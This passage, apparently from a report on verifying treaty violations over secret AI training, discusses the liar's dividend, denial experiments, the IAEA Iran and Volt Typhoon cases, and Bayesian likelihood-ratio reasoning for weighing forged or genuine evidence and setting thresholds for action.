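The possibility of forgery also helps a guilty state. Suppose State A's dossier is genuine and State B did train the model. State B can still call the dossier a fabrication, and this claim will sound more plausible the more examiners know about invented logs, stolen keys and planted files.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. They imagined someone accused on the basis of genuine audio or video. If the public knows that software can fake recordings convincingly, that person can dismiss the recording as a fake, and some people will believe it. The dividend therefore grows as people learn more about fakes. Chesney and Citron also described a riskier method, in which the liar produces altered evidence that contradicts the accusation,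 as State B would if it doctored its power readings.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake. Suppose 80 of every 100 incriminating exhibits are genuine and none are signed. Someone who knows nothing else should give a denial a 20 percent chance of being true. Now suppose 60 of the genuine exhibits carry signatures that no forger can imitate. The dividend on those 60 falls to zero, but half of the 40 unsigned exhibits are fake, so the dividend on them rises to 50 percent.

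Signing therefore makes unsigned evidence easier to deny. This effect should still be tiny for ordinary pictures, since so few have credentials. Even when chip reports are signed, State B can gain a little by calling them fake, because it can claim that someone stole the keys.

### Experiments with voters

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work by running five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript. The other three used only text.

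The researchers then showed participants a reply from the politician, which the researchers had written. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing, blamed general confusion about what is true, or blamed political opponents. When blaming confusion, the politician said "you can't know what's true these days", according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*.

When people read a written report of the scandal, a denial that blamed confusion raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and one that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) These effects are modest, but a single short statement produced them. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of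 those who read a denial. Support rose even among voters from the other party.

Denials worked much less well against video, with no clear effect in three of four tests. The exception came from an experiment held just after the 2022 elections, in which blaming opponents produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. The wording may explain part of the difference between text and video, because the politicians called the videos deepfakes but said only that the written stories were false and misleading.

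It is less clear whether people believed the denials. In the last experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no reply thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who read a denial. Participants in the earlier experiments answered a vaguer question, and their answers showed no consistent change. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not clearly better than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues also found that the small gain in support from claiming misinformation disappeared when a fact-check rejected the claim.

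Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect with video. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied, and about 3.0 when they apologised.

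This contradicts the American result less directly than it seems to, because the German experiment had no group that saw no reply, and apologising for being drunk at work may lower a politician's rating. Only about a sixth of the difference was linked to participants' thinking the video was manipulated, so most of the liar's advantage seems to have come from something else, such as not having admitted anything.

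In an earlier experiment, *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed participants a genuine political video about the European Union's climate policy and a false fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both labels made the video less credible, and the effect was still there three days later, but neither changed people's views on the policy. Participants found the deepfake charge less credible than the charge of inaccuracy, so a state may be harder to believe when it alleges a forgery than when it alleges a mistake.

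### Voters and treaty bodies

None of these experiments tested inspectors or diplomats. The participants spent a few minutes on a scandal and couldn't ask for the original recording, whereas an examiner can spend weeks and question both sides. Courts are a closer comparison. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* describes lawyers who have tried a "deepfake defense". One of them represented Guy Reffitt, who was charged over the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and convicted by a jury in 2022.

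Some of the results may still apply to the governments that act on an examiner's finding. Most of State A's dossier consists of logs, invoices and files, which are closer to the written reports in the American experiments than to the videos. State B can also blame an opponent, as in the experiments, by telling its allies that State A wants to cripple its industry. Chesney and Citron expected the intelligence agencies of capable governments to weigh possible fakes sensibly, and thought the greater danger was that a fake would inflame the public and limit a government's choices. A false denial could have the same effect. An examiner might recognize it as false at once, while voters in a third country pressed their government to block an inspection.

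False charges of fabrication can also come from people outside government, as happened with genuine images from the 2026 war in Iran. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a case that began when American strikes hit an elementary school in the city of Minab on 28 February. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some accounts run by Iranians abroad who oppose the regime called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that in March an account on X made the same charge against a New York Times picture of crowds in Tehran, which a photojournalist had taken.

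Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. That record gave people a reason to doubt the Minab photograph, but it had no bearing on whether the graves were real. Likewise, State A's past lies should make an examiner check its dossier more carefully, but they can't show that the dossier is false.

Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false claim that evidence is fake only has to create doubt for a while. That might be enough for State B if the treaty's council has to decide within days and by consensus. They also describe how someone used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a genuine 2024 photograph from Gaza. The altered version then circulated as supposed proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. If State B announces that it has found an obvious forgery in the dossier, the examiner should first check whether State A's copy contains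 it.

### Iran and the "alleged studies"

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how specialists handled a state's denial over several years, though it concerned nuclear weapons and applies to AI only by analogy. The dispute centred on documents that became known as the "alleged studies". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of material, including letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The documents described work on a uranium compound, on high explosives and on fitting a new payload into a missile.

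Between February and May 2008, the agency showed Iran material from the collection. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that accepted some of the names of people, places and organisations, but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". The assessment focused on faults in the documents' form and format.

Iran's state news agency, IRNA, made a broader case in *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* (8 November 2011). It argued that the accusations all came from one laptop, allegedly stolen in 2004, and that neither Iran nor the IAEA had seen an original document. It said the United States had refused Iran's repeated requests for an independent team to examine the material. IRNA also argued that Farsi text, seals and letterheads wouldn't prove that the documents came from Iran. Even if they did come from Iran, it said, they might describe conventional weapons, since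 they didn't show any use of nuclear material. And if the work was nuclear, IRNA said, it consisted of computer simulations and had never become practical.

Some of these objections were reasonable. An examiner can't test the ink or paper of an electronic file, and a competent forger would use the names of real people. But arguing that the documents were harmless doesn't help show that they were fake, so an examiner would have to assess the two claims separately.

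The IAEA relied mainly on how consistent the documents were with each other and with other information. It described them as technically complex and interconnected, and said they included the kind of working correspondence that a formal programme would produce. More than ten member states had also supplied information, including financial records and details of foreign travel by people said to be involved, and the agency had done its own research and interviews. It found the information "overall, credible", which does not mean it found every page credible.

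For example, one member state reported that Iran had tested a system for setting off explosives across a curved surface, with dimensions consistent with those of the missile payload in the alleged studies. The agency also had strong indications that a foreign weapons expert had helped with the work. It confirmed in three ways, including by asking him, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds. A forger in another country couldn't have arranged his stay afterwards, though it doesn't prove what he worked on.

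Critics thought the agency had been too trusting. Common Dreams wrote in September 2009 that the agency had made little or no effort to test the documents or question the governments that held them. The next month, Common Dreams (2009) reported a fierce dispute between two IAEA departments over whether the documents were genuine. The 2011 report partly answers this criticism by stating that the agency had met several times with the state that supplied the documents and asked about its forensic tests and underlying sources. But the report doesn't give the results of those tests.

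The number of sources is also less reassuring than it seems. Most of the details about the main programme came from the alleged studies. For some of the work allegedly done after 2003, the news agency IPS noted that only one or two unnamed states had supplied the information. Because the IAEA didn't name the states, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had learned of the work separately or from each other, as happened with the Niger papers.

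Outsiders could check a few points. Two Iranian researchers had presented papers in 2005 on fast-acting detonators of a type that appeared in the documents. Iran told the IAEA that it had developed them for civil and conventional military uses, but didn't explain what it needed them for. Outsiders could also see in satellite images that Iran had cleared a site in Tehran where a defence-linked research centre had worked. Iran said it was returning the land to the city. The IAEA (2015) repeated its view that the information was credible overall. Despite the faulty graph, it also concluded that Iran had done weapons-related modelling. That conclusion makes it very unlikely that someone had invented the whole subject.

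### Volt Typhoon

Like Iran, China said its accusers had made up the charge, but it also named a different culprit. In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest allies said the Chinese state was sponsoring a hacking group that had broken into American infrastructure networks. Microsoft called the group Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the agencies added that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

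China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center answered with three reports between April and October 2024. The first linked Volt Typhoon to a ransomware gang called Dark Power, partly because internet addresses in one security company's report on the gang also appeared in material about Volt Typhoon. The centre said American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to win larger budgets and keep their surveillance powers. It later pointed to Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks exposed in 2017. Marble can disguise where malware comes from and insert text in foreign languages, including Chinese.

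Outsiders could check parts of both accounts. The American agencies had published commands and file hashes from the intrusions, so network owners could search their own records for them. The American company Lumen had independently described the network of hijacked routers that the hackers used to hide their location. This evidence strongly suggests that the intrusions were real. The public evidence about who ordered them is weaker, because the agencies didn't publish all the intelligence they relied on.

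The Chinese centre's technical points were also specific enough to test, but they proved little. Unrelated hackers can use the same rented or hijacked computers, so shared addresses are weak evidence of a connection. A ransomware gang would normally demand money rather than wait quietly in a network for years. Marble shows that the CIA could disguise malware, but not that it did so here, and the Volt Typhoon hackers relied mainly on tools already installed on victims' computers. The motive the centre alleged would apply to almost any accusation by an agency that needs funding.

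In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had made remarks that the Americans present took as a tacit admission. The report relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check it. If it is accurate, the officials said something different in private from what Chinese agencies had published.

### Judging a denial

An examiner should first find out whether State B has named a specific fault in the evidence. A vague denial, such as "Anyone could have written this log", could be made about any text log. A specific one, such as "The serial numbers in rows 40 to 90 belong to chips that we returned in March", can help settle the matter. A vague denial counts against State B only if State B has seen the evidence, since it can't point out mistakes in a file it hasn't read.

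A specific fault can still have an innocent explanation. Alimardani and Rigot describe a young man in Gaza who was raising money online when people accused him of being AI-generated. They had noticed garbled English on his blanket, but misspelled decorative text is common on mass-produced fabrics. If State B points to a log entry with an impossible date, the examiner should check whether one server's clock was wrong.

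The examiner then asks whether someone other than State B can test the alleged fault. The chip maker can check the serial numbers, and the grid company can check a claim that the site had no power for a week. State B may well be right that State A wants to damage a competitor, but the power log could still be genuine.

State B's offer to provide records or access matters most if it could expose a lie. A guilty state can safely offer a tour of a different data centre, but letting the examiner choose which days of sealed records to open could ruin its defence. The examiner should also give State B credit for offers that the accuser blocked. If the United States did refuse an independent examination of the alleged studies, as IRNA claimed, that refusal weakened the accusers' position rather than Iran's.

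Finally, the examiner compares State B's successive accounts. State B should put its first denial in writing and lodge a hash of it with the neutral party. Suppose it says in June that it owns no H100s, in July that it owns 10,000 but uses them to serve customers, and in August that it did train a model but stayed under the limit. If each change came just after new evidence disproved the previous version, the denial deserves very little weight. The IAEA made a similar complaint about Iran, which sometimes gave contradictory answers and was late to acknowledge undeclared activities.

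Honest governments also correct themselves. The minister who issues the first denial may know nothing about a military data centre, and engineers may need weeks to find the right records. If State B corrects a mistake before anyone else notices it, that is a good sign that it is being honest. State B can also offer fallback arguments without changing its story, provided it sets them out from the start.

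### Refusals and limited disclosures

A refusal to open a data centre is hard to interpret because an innocent state may have customers' data, military work or chip designs to protect. If nine in ten innocent states and all guilty ones would refuse an unrestricted search, the examiner would learn almost nothing from a refusal. Now suppose the examiner asks for one day's electricity use, and one in ten innocent states and seven in ten guilty ones would refuse. A refusal would then be much stronger evidence of guilt, because a guilty state would be seven times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. The examiner should therefore ask for the smallest disclosure that could prove State B's account wrong.

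| Disclosure | What State B can keep secret | Denial it could disprove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed meter data for a few days | All other readings; what the chips computed | "The site was shut" | A lawful load can use as much power |
| Fresh challenge to the chips | Data, weights and programs | "We never had those chips" | What the chips did in April |
| Managed visit | Covered screens, labels and equipment | "The hall holds only a few hundred chips" | What State B removed earlier |

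Sealed meter data are readings whose hash a neutral party already holds. Suppose State B says the hall was closed for repairs throughout April, when the alleged run would have used about 340 megawatt-hours a day. The examiner picks 15 April and checks the sealed reading. If it is 10 megawatt-hours, the run can't have taken place there as described. If it is 340, State B's claim that the hall was closed for repairs is false.

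State B might say instead that the chips were serving customers. The daily total would then be much less useful, and the examiner would need readings taken often enough to show the rhythm of training. Such readings could reveal more about the work than State B wants to disclose. Inspectors could analyse them on a computer inside State B's building and take away only the result, provided both sides had agreed on the software and tested it on known examples.

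A fresh challenge reveals which chips are present, but not what they are computing. If their identities match those in the dossier, State B can no longer deny ever having had them, though it could still argue that State A stole the chips' keys.

On a managed visit, State B could cover customers' names, screens and sensitive machines, but inspectors would choose which racks to count and which servers to switch off. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. State B could, for example, let inspectors measure a covered rack's power and network connections. If it covered half the hall and offered no such alternative, the visit would do little to clear State B.

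The examiner should get State B's account in writing before choosing among these tests, because a guilty state will volunteer the ones it expects to pass. If the hall has been empty since June, for example, a guilty State B could welcome a visit but withhold April's meter readings. If State B objects to a test, it should explain which secret the test would expose and propose another that could still disprove its account. An innocent state can usually do this, though it may need time to consult its engineers. If State B rejects every version, including those that release only a yes-or-no answer, protecting secrets becomes a poor explanation for its refusal.

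## Weighing the exhibits together and stating a finding

The examiner now has a result for each exhibit, along with State B's answers or refusals. Some of these support the accusation and others don't, and any of them could be wrong. When combining them, the examiner has to avoid counting the same evidence twice and allow for the possibility that somebody invented all of it. The probabilities in this section are made up to show the method, except those taken from a source.

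### The odds rule

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. Suppose a power recording with the rhythm of training would turn up in 80 percent of cases where State B carried out the run and in 8 percent of cases where it didn't. The ratio is then 10. If the two percentages were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the recording would be worthless as evidence, however rare such recordings were.

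The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the rule for using this number:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose that before the dossier arrived, the odds that State B had carried out such a run were 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance. If three independent exhibits each have a ratio of 10, the odds become

(1/9) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000/9,

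which is a chance of about 99 percent.

### Exhibits from the same source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the exhibits are independent, meaning that an error in one wouldn't make errors in the others more likely. Suppose all three came from one source who could have forged them together. Anyone who forged the first would have made the other two match it, so those two add almost no evidence. The joint ratio may be only 10, which gives odds of 10 to 9, or a probability of 53 percent.

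A paediatrician made this mistake at the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died within a few years of each other. He testified that the chance of one such death from natural causes in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for both. But a genetic or environmental cause could have affected both children, just as one forger can fake several exhibits. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and she later won on appeal.

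Digital exhibits can also share an innocent error. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* notes that digital forensics is much more prone to systematic errors than to random ones. If the same faulty program converted the times in the power log and the training log, both could be off by an hour and still agree.

The examiner should therefore group the exhibits by who could have made or altered them, give each group one ratio, and multiply those ratios together. If one agent supplied the training log, the chip reports and the weights file, they belong in one group. An image from a satellite company's archive belongs in another, unless State A has influence over the company. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) discusses the C-Scale, a scale for digital evidence that similarly rates a conclusion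 more highly when several independent sources agree, particularly if they are hard to tamper with.

*A defense of Columbo* (2010) shows why several weak but independent exhibits can be better than one very strong one. Suppose a single exhibit would have a ratio of 10 billion if forgery were impossible, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an innocent state would face a forged version. Its real ratio is then at most 1,000. Ten independent exhibits with a ratio of 10 each would also multiply to 10 billion, but the same risk of forgery in each would lower the total only to about 9 billion, provided the forgeries were unconnected.

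### The ceiling that framing sets

A likelihood ratio is one probability divided by another. The top number, the chance of seeing this dossier if State B is guilty, can't be more than 1. The bottom number is the chance of seeing it if State B is innocent. If an innocent State B would face a dossier this good with probability q, because somebody framed it, the bottom number can't be less than q. Therefore

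likelihood ratio ≤ 1/q.

If q is 2 percent, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 50. If the starting odds are 1 to 9, the final odds can't exceed 50 to 9, which is a probability of about 85 percent.

Adding exhibits doesn't raise this limit. Suppose a guilty state would always leave these exhibits, a forger would always supply all of them, and each has a 10 percent chance of arising from an honest mistake.

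| Exhibits | Ratio if nobody could forge them | Ratio if q is 2% | Chance that the accusation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 48% |
| 2 | 100 | 34 | 79% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 48 | 84% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 50 | 85% |

The true limit is probably lower, because many real violations would never produce such a complete dossier. If only half of them did, the ratio would be at most 25 and the chance at most 74 percent.

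More evidence can sometimes reduce confidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how the probability of guilt changes as more witnesses pick the same suspect from a police line-up. They used experiments in which witnesses had missed the real culprit 48 percent of the time, and assumed that 1 percent of line-ups were so biased that 90 percent of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from 50 percent, the probability of guilt never reached 95 percent, however many witnesses agreed, and it began to fall after the third witness because so much agreement was more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one. They point out that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants whom all its judges had found guilty.

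The same thing happens with a dossier only if forged exhibits are more likely than genuine ones to pass every test. That is plausible, because genuine records contain mistakes too, but nobody has measured it for AI records. An examiner shouldn't mark a dossier down for being flawless without evidence of how often genuine records have flaws.

### A measurement that the forger didn't control

One good measurement by the examiner can move the odds when ten more exhibits from State A can't. Suppose the dossier has taken the odds to their limit of 50 to 9. The examiner then obtains power readings that the grid company recorded at the substation every half second and whose hashes the company lodged before the accusation. The rhythm of training would appear in these readings in, say, 80 percent of cases if State B were guilty and 4 percent if it were innocent.

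If the rhythm is there, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the odds of guilt rise to 1000 to 9, a 99 percent chance. If it isn't, the ratio is 0.20/0.96, or about 0.21, and the chance of guilt falls to 54 percent. The reading can shift the odds this much because forging State A's dossier wouldn't have changed the grid company's recordings.

State A could still have planned for the test by choosing a site that it knew trained small, lawful models. In that case, the rhythm might appear in 40 percent of innocent cases. The ratio would then be 2, and finding the rhythm would raise the chance of guilt only from 85 to 92 percent. The best tests are therefore those that State A couldn't foresee, such as re-running jobs that the examiner picks at random from State B's hashed records.

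### Disputed starting odds

Governments will disagree about the starting odds. State A will say that State B has cheated on every treaty it ever signed, while State B will say it has never broken one. An examiner who picks a number between them is making a political choice.

The examiner can avoid this by reporting the likelihood ratio and showing what it implies for people who start from different beliefs.

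| Chance before the evidence | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 50 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 34% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 99.9% |

With a ratio of 1,000, the three starting points all lead to more than 90 percent, so the dispute hardly matters, but it determines the answer when the ratio is 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, in which 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would have matched the child's genes. Anyone who had initially thought there was at least a 0.8 percent chance that the defendant was the father should have ended up above 90 percent.

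Chip counts help set the starting odds without relying on political judgment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, and could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. An accusation that State B had hidden 5 million chips would therefore be very hard to believe. State A's figure of 10,000 is only about 1 percent of the untraced chips, so it is consistent with the count, but the count doesn't show that State B had any of them.

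### An unknown risk of framing

It is also hard to estimate q, because there are no known forgeries of this kind to calculate it from. It also depends on how much a forger stands to gain, which changes with the political situation.

An examiner can reason about a probability without knowing it exactly. In *Constrained Bayesian Networks*, Beaumont and Huth (2017) developed a method that leaves unknown probabilities as variables and calculates the range of possible results. They tried it on an imaginary nuclear inspection, using a model based on a design from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The host state presents a boxed item as a nuclear weapon, and inspectors test it with a device that shows only a red or green light. Because the host state built the devices, the inspectors take some unused ones away to check for tampering.

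Beaumont and Huth didn't know how the host would cheat, but they showed that in their model the chance of finding a tampered device was never more than 20 percent. If the host was cheating, checking five devices instead of one raised the chance of finding tampering by as much as 31 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 7, depending on the inspectors' skill. Checking five was worse only if the inspectors were much less skilled when checking five than when checking one. The decision to check five was therefore fairly safe even though the skill levels were unknown.

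The examiner can treat q in the same way. If q is between 0.5 and 10 percent, the ratio can be at most 200 at the low end of that range and at most 10 at the high end. Someone who initially put the probability of a violation at 10 percent could then raise it to at most 96 percent in the first case and 53 percent in the second. These limits are far apart, but both are low enough to reject a claim by State A that its dossier alone makes the violation 99.9 percent certain.

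Better tests also lower q. If a test exposes nine in ten forgeries and fails almost no genuine dossiers, passing it reduces a q of 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. This raises the limit on the ratio to 500 and the highest possible result to 98 percent.

### How to word a conclusion

Forensic laboratories often express likelihood ratios in words. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes an effort to introduce a common approach in nearly sixty European laboratories. Examiners compare competing hypotheses and report how much more probable the findings are under one than under the other. The British government's Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies to criminal cases in England and Wales, offers this scale:

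| Likelihood ratio | If A rather than B is true, the observations are |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | no more probable |
| 3 to 10 | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | very much more probable |

SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, uses different words, describing support as limited, moderate, strong or very strong. No established wording exists for a dossier about AI training, and the digital forensics specialist Casey notes that the US Justice Department's standard wording for expert testimony doesn't cover digital evidence.

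These scales describe the strength of the evidence, not the chance that the accused is guilty. A ratio of 50 doesn't mean that State B is 50 times as likely to be guilty as innocent, because its likelihood of guilt also depends on the starting odds. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. NIST's *Communicating forensic findings* explains that under the European guideline, an expert assesses the value of the findings but gives no opinion on which account is true. In court, the judge or jury decides which account is true. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council would decide. The examiner should give the Council the table of starting beliefs as well as the ratio.

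The examiner also has to say exactly which claim the evidence supports. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes between where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether it was an offence. For State A's dossier, these become three separate claims:

- The training log came from State B's server.
- State B's chips trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- State B broke the agreement.

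Evidence that strongly supports the first claim may only weakly support the second, because an intruder could have planted the log. The third claim is a legal question for the council.

A finding on the grid company's readings might say: "The examiner estimates that these readings are 10 to 100 times more probable if the site was training a large model than if it was serving users." This is more useful than saying that the readings are "consistent with" training, since they may also be consistent with other work. It also names the alternative, which the IAEA's phrase "overall, credible" did not. If State B offers no account, the examiner can supply an alternative but should say so. Like Baute's second explanation in the PNNL interview, it gives readers something to compare the accusation with.

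When experts can draw only on their experience, the regulator wants them to say so, and it forbids anyone from converting their words into a number. This applies to much of an AI dossier, because nobody has collected hundreds of genuine and forged training logs to compare. The council should therefore treat a combined percentage as a check on its reasoning, not as a measurement.

### When a guilty state is framed

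The examiner should report a finding that an exhibit is forged separately from any finding that the accusation is false. State A might know from a secret source that State B carried out the run, and forge the invoices because it can't reveal the source. A third state might try to discredit a genuine dossier by adding a forgery to it.

A forgery should still count against the accusation. Suppose that before the examiner finds one, the only strong evidence is the grid company's reading, with a ratio of 20. If the odds of guilt started at 1 to 9, the reading raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 percent. The examiner then proves that State A forged the invoices. If State A would forge them in 20 percent of cases where State B was guilty and in 60 percent where it was innocent, the discovery has a ratio of one third. The odds fall to 20 to 27, a probability of 43 percent.

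State B is then more likely innocent than guilty, but the examiner couldn't reasonably clear it. The correct finding would be that the invoices are false, that other exhibits from the same source deserve little weight, and that the power readings still need an explanation.

### How certain a government should be before it acts

The certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. If p is the chance that the accusation is true, and acting against an innocent state does nine times as much harm as failing to act against a guilty one, then the expected harm is 9 × (1 − p) from acting and p from not acting. Acting does less expected harm only if p is above 90 percent. In general, if acting wrongly does c times as much harm as wrongly failing to act, the threshold is c/(1 + c).

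| Step | Illustrative value of c | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 0.1 | 9% |
| Short suspension of chip sales | 1 | 50% |
| Lasting sanctions | 9 | 90% |
| Military strike on a data centre | 99 | 99% |

An inspection needs much less certainty because it does limited harm if the accusation is false, and it produces new evidence. In the example where q is 2 percent, State A's dossier could justify an inspection and a short suspension of sales, but it could never justify lasting sanctions without evidence from another source. With the grid company's reading, the chance rises to 99.1 percent, just above the threshold for a strike. But if q were 3 percent, it would be 98.7 percent, just below the threshold. Nobody could estimate q that precisely, so the calculation can't justify a strike. The draft treaty sets no such threshold for its "protective actions".

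Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might instead judge failing to stop a real project to be nine times as bad as striking an innocent state, which would lower the threshold for a strike to 10 percent. This argument has force if a government must either strike now or never act, but it can usually inspect first, so it should compare a strike with the risk of waiting a few days. A low threshold would also encourage forgery, which would raise q and make every dossier weaker evidence.

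Even a high probability may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that a court should also have all the evidence a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce. The examiner should therefore list the records still missing, who holds them and how long it would take to get them. If the grid company could supply its readings tomorrow, a government that struck today on a 99 percent estimate would be choosing to act without the evidence most likely to show it was wrong.
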